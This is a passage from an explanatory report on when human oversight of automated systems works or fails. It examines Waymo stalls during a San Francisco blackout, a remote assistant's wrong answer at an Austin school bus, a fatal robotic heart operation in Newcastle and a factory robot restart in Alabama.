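| About 5 p.m. | Requests for human confirmation rose well above normal, and answers slowed down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended the service and sped up the return of its cars |
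| Next day | Service resumed, except in areas still without power |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. The filing counts stops, and one car could stop several times, although a San Francisco County Transportation Authority hearing summary (SFCTA, 2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, about 63 in all.

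According to SFCTA, Waymo cars blocking the roads delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

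The remote staff could not respond in time. Any fixed staff can handle only so many requests, and delays can grow suddenly once demand passes that limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 people each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. Hardly any request waits when 100 arrive each minute, but at 200 the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request joins a queue of 600 and waits more than four minutes. One employee for every 43 cars is enough only if the cars need help at different times, and a power cut makes many of them need it together. Waiting cars also add to congestion, which can lead to further stops.

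The firefighters lacked the authority to direct a stopped car. Someone standing beside it could see where it needed to go, but had to reach Waymo by phone or move the car by hand. First responders moved two cars themselves.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fits the hour between 5 p.m. and the suspension, but the cars were designed to wait for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

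Waymo's main remedy was therefore to rely on people less. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests for human checks. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. Fewer checks will shorten the queue, but Waymo hasn't published how often a remote employee stopped a car from wrongly entering a dark junction, so nobody outside the company can tell how much protection the checks gave. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. Since July 2026, state law has required a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

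### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, Texas, a remote assistant answered a car's request promptly enough but gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other vehicles then passed the bus.

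The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped the car correctly, but the remote assistant's answer set it moving again. The assistant misunderstood the situation, and the NTSB hasn't yet explained why. Distance seems an unlikely explanation, since the assistant was in the United States and the car was standing still. Drivers on the scene made the same error in the five other vehicles that passed the bus, so it wasn't limited to remote work.

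A better design might treat the two answers differently, because an assistant who wrongly says the signals are on only makes the car wait a little longer, while one who wrongly says they're off may cause it to hit a child. The software could accept a "yes" from one person but, after a "no", require a second person to confirm it or wait until the bus moves off. Both options would delay the car, and the second could leave it stuck behind a broken-down bus.

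Earlier incidents had a different cause. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* to NHTSA (2025), an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. An assistant could have prevented these errors by telling the car to stay put, but only if the software had requested advice.

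Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In a letter that NHTSA published, Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo reassured the district about the updates in a letter of 5 November. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not yet have received the update, but a missing update can't explain the January incident. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

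### A heart operation that changed method partway

Stephen Pettitt, a 69-year-old retired music teacher, died in March 2015 after surgeons at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle used a robot to repair a valve in his heart. It was the first robotic operation of its kind in Britain. An inquest, the English court procedure for establishing how someone died, took place in November 2018. The public account rests mainly on press reports of the evidence, and the inquest produced no second-by-second reconstruction like the one for Tempe.

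The surgeon operated the robot from a console, so he had more continuous control than the person in any of the vehicle cases. The problems were in the team's preparation and communication. The surgeon had limited training on the robot. He and the assistant at the operating table had trouble hearing each other, and the team had to redo stitches. Two experts who had come to support the team left before the operation ended. Bleeding then obscured the camera, and the surgeon lost his view. The team converted to open surgery, but by then the heart was working very poorly, and Pettitt died a few days later.

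Once the picture was lost, the surgeon could no longer tell what was happening inside the chest, and the time already spent on the repair had left less margin for the conversion. He had the authority to abandon the robot whenever he chose, but a surgeon who is still learning a method may find it hard to judge whether a slow repair is about to succeed or should end. The experts could have helped with that decision if they had stayed. A team can also agree on limits beforehand, as the researchers in San Diego did for their humanoid robot, so that the decision depends less on the surgeon's confidence at the time.

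The coroner, Karen Dilks, concluded that Pettitt had died of complications of the operation and in part because the team had used robotic assistance. The inquest heard that conventional surgery would have carried only a 1% to 2% risk of death. On that evidence, the most useful override would have been to choose conventional surgery before the first incision, because converting later meant starting from a much worse position. The hospital trust apologised, and the coroner raised concerns about the lack of national benchmarks for training on new medical technology.

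### A restart inside a robot cell

Regina Elsea, 20, worked at Ajin USA, a factory in Cusseta, Alabama, that made parts for Hyundai and Kia cars. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped the assembly line. Elsea and three colleagues went into the robot cell to clear the fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died the next day.

The workers hadn't carried out *lockout*, a procedure in which everyone who enters a machine first cuts off its energy supply and secures the switch with a personal padlock. The machine can't restart until each person has come out and removed their own lock. In both Elsea's case and OSHA's example of the worker who cleaned a sensor's reflector, the robot had stopped because of a missing signal, and restoring the signal could set it moving again.

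A stationary robot looks the same whether it has no power or is waiting for a sensor. The workers entered a cell that was not in a safe state, and once the arm moved, nobody had time to reach a stop button. A skilled operator at the controls would not have been a good substitute for a padlock either, because the operator might not have known that four people were inside.

OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020, Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout rule. The court fined it $500,000, ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate and sentenced it to three years' probation, during which it had to follow a safety plan. The change needed was lockout, which US rules had already required for decades.

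### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could intervene | Main link that broke | What a human takeover could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Test driver in the seat | Noticing | Probably prevented the crash, if the driver had been watching |
| Cruise, 2023 | Nobody on board | Understanding, by the software; the car then left a safe state | Little from a distance; perhaps a lot from the driver's seat |
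| Power cut, 2025 | Remote staff; firefighters on the street | Time for the staff; authority for the firefighters | Cleared blocked roads sooner |
| Austin, 2026 | Remote assistant | Understanding | Nothing was needed; the human answer made things worse |
| Newcastle, 2015 | Surgeon at the console | Understanding and time | Conversion came too late to save the patient; an earlier one might have helped |
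| Cusseta, 2016 | Colleagues in the cell | A safe state before entry | Nothing, once the arm moved |

The table makes each failure look more obvious than it was at the time. In Tempe, the 5.6 seconds that mattered made up about 0.5% of a 19-minute drive, and the driver couldn't know in advance when they would come. That doesn't excuse watching a phone, but it does mean that a safeguard based on continuous attention demands a lot of the driver. In Newcastle, the decision to persist with the robot looks wrong partly because the patient died. If he had recovered after an equally long and difficult repair, there would have been no inquest.

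Six cases also can't show which link in the takeover route fails most often, because investigators seldom examine successful overrides. Five of the cases come from the United States, and two involve the same company. The Austin incident is unusual because nobody was hurt, but the NTSB examined it because similar incidents kept happening, so this near miss wasn't selected at random either.

Rates would allow a fairer comparison, but the counts needed to calculate them are often missing. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, and that human drivers used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in the Austin district. Waymo had at least two dozen violations there by January 2026. Human drivers also made far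 more trips, so these totals don't show which group commits more violations per encounter.

It is also unclear how well most of the remedies work. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, and Cruise's robotaxi service closed before its revised software had carried the public for long. Waymo's school-bus update has been in use for longer, and NHTSA is still examining the results. Waymo's changes for power cuts may work well in small outages, but the queue of requests waiting for a human answer won't face the same load until a large part of a city loses power again.
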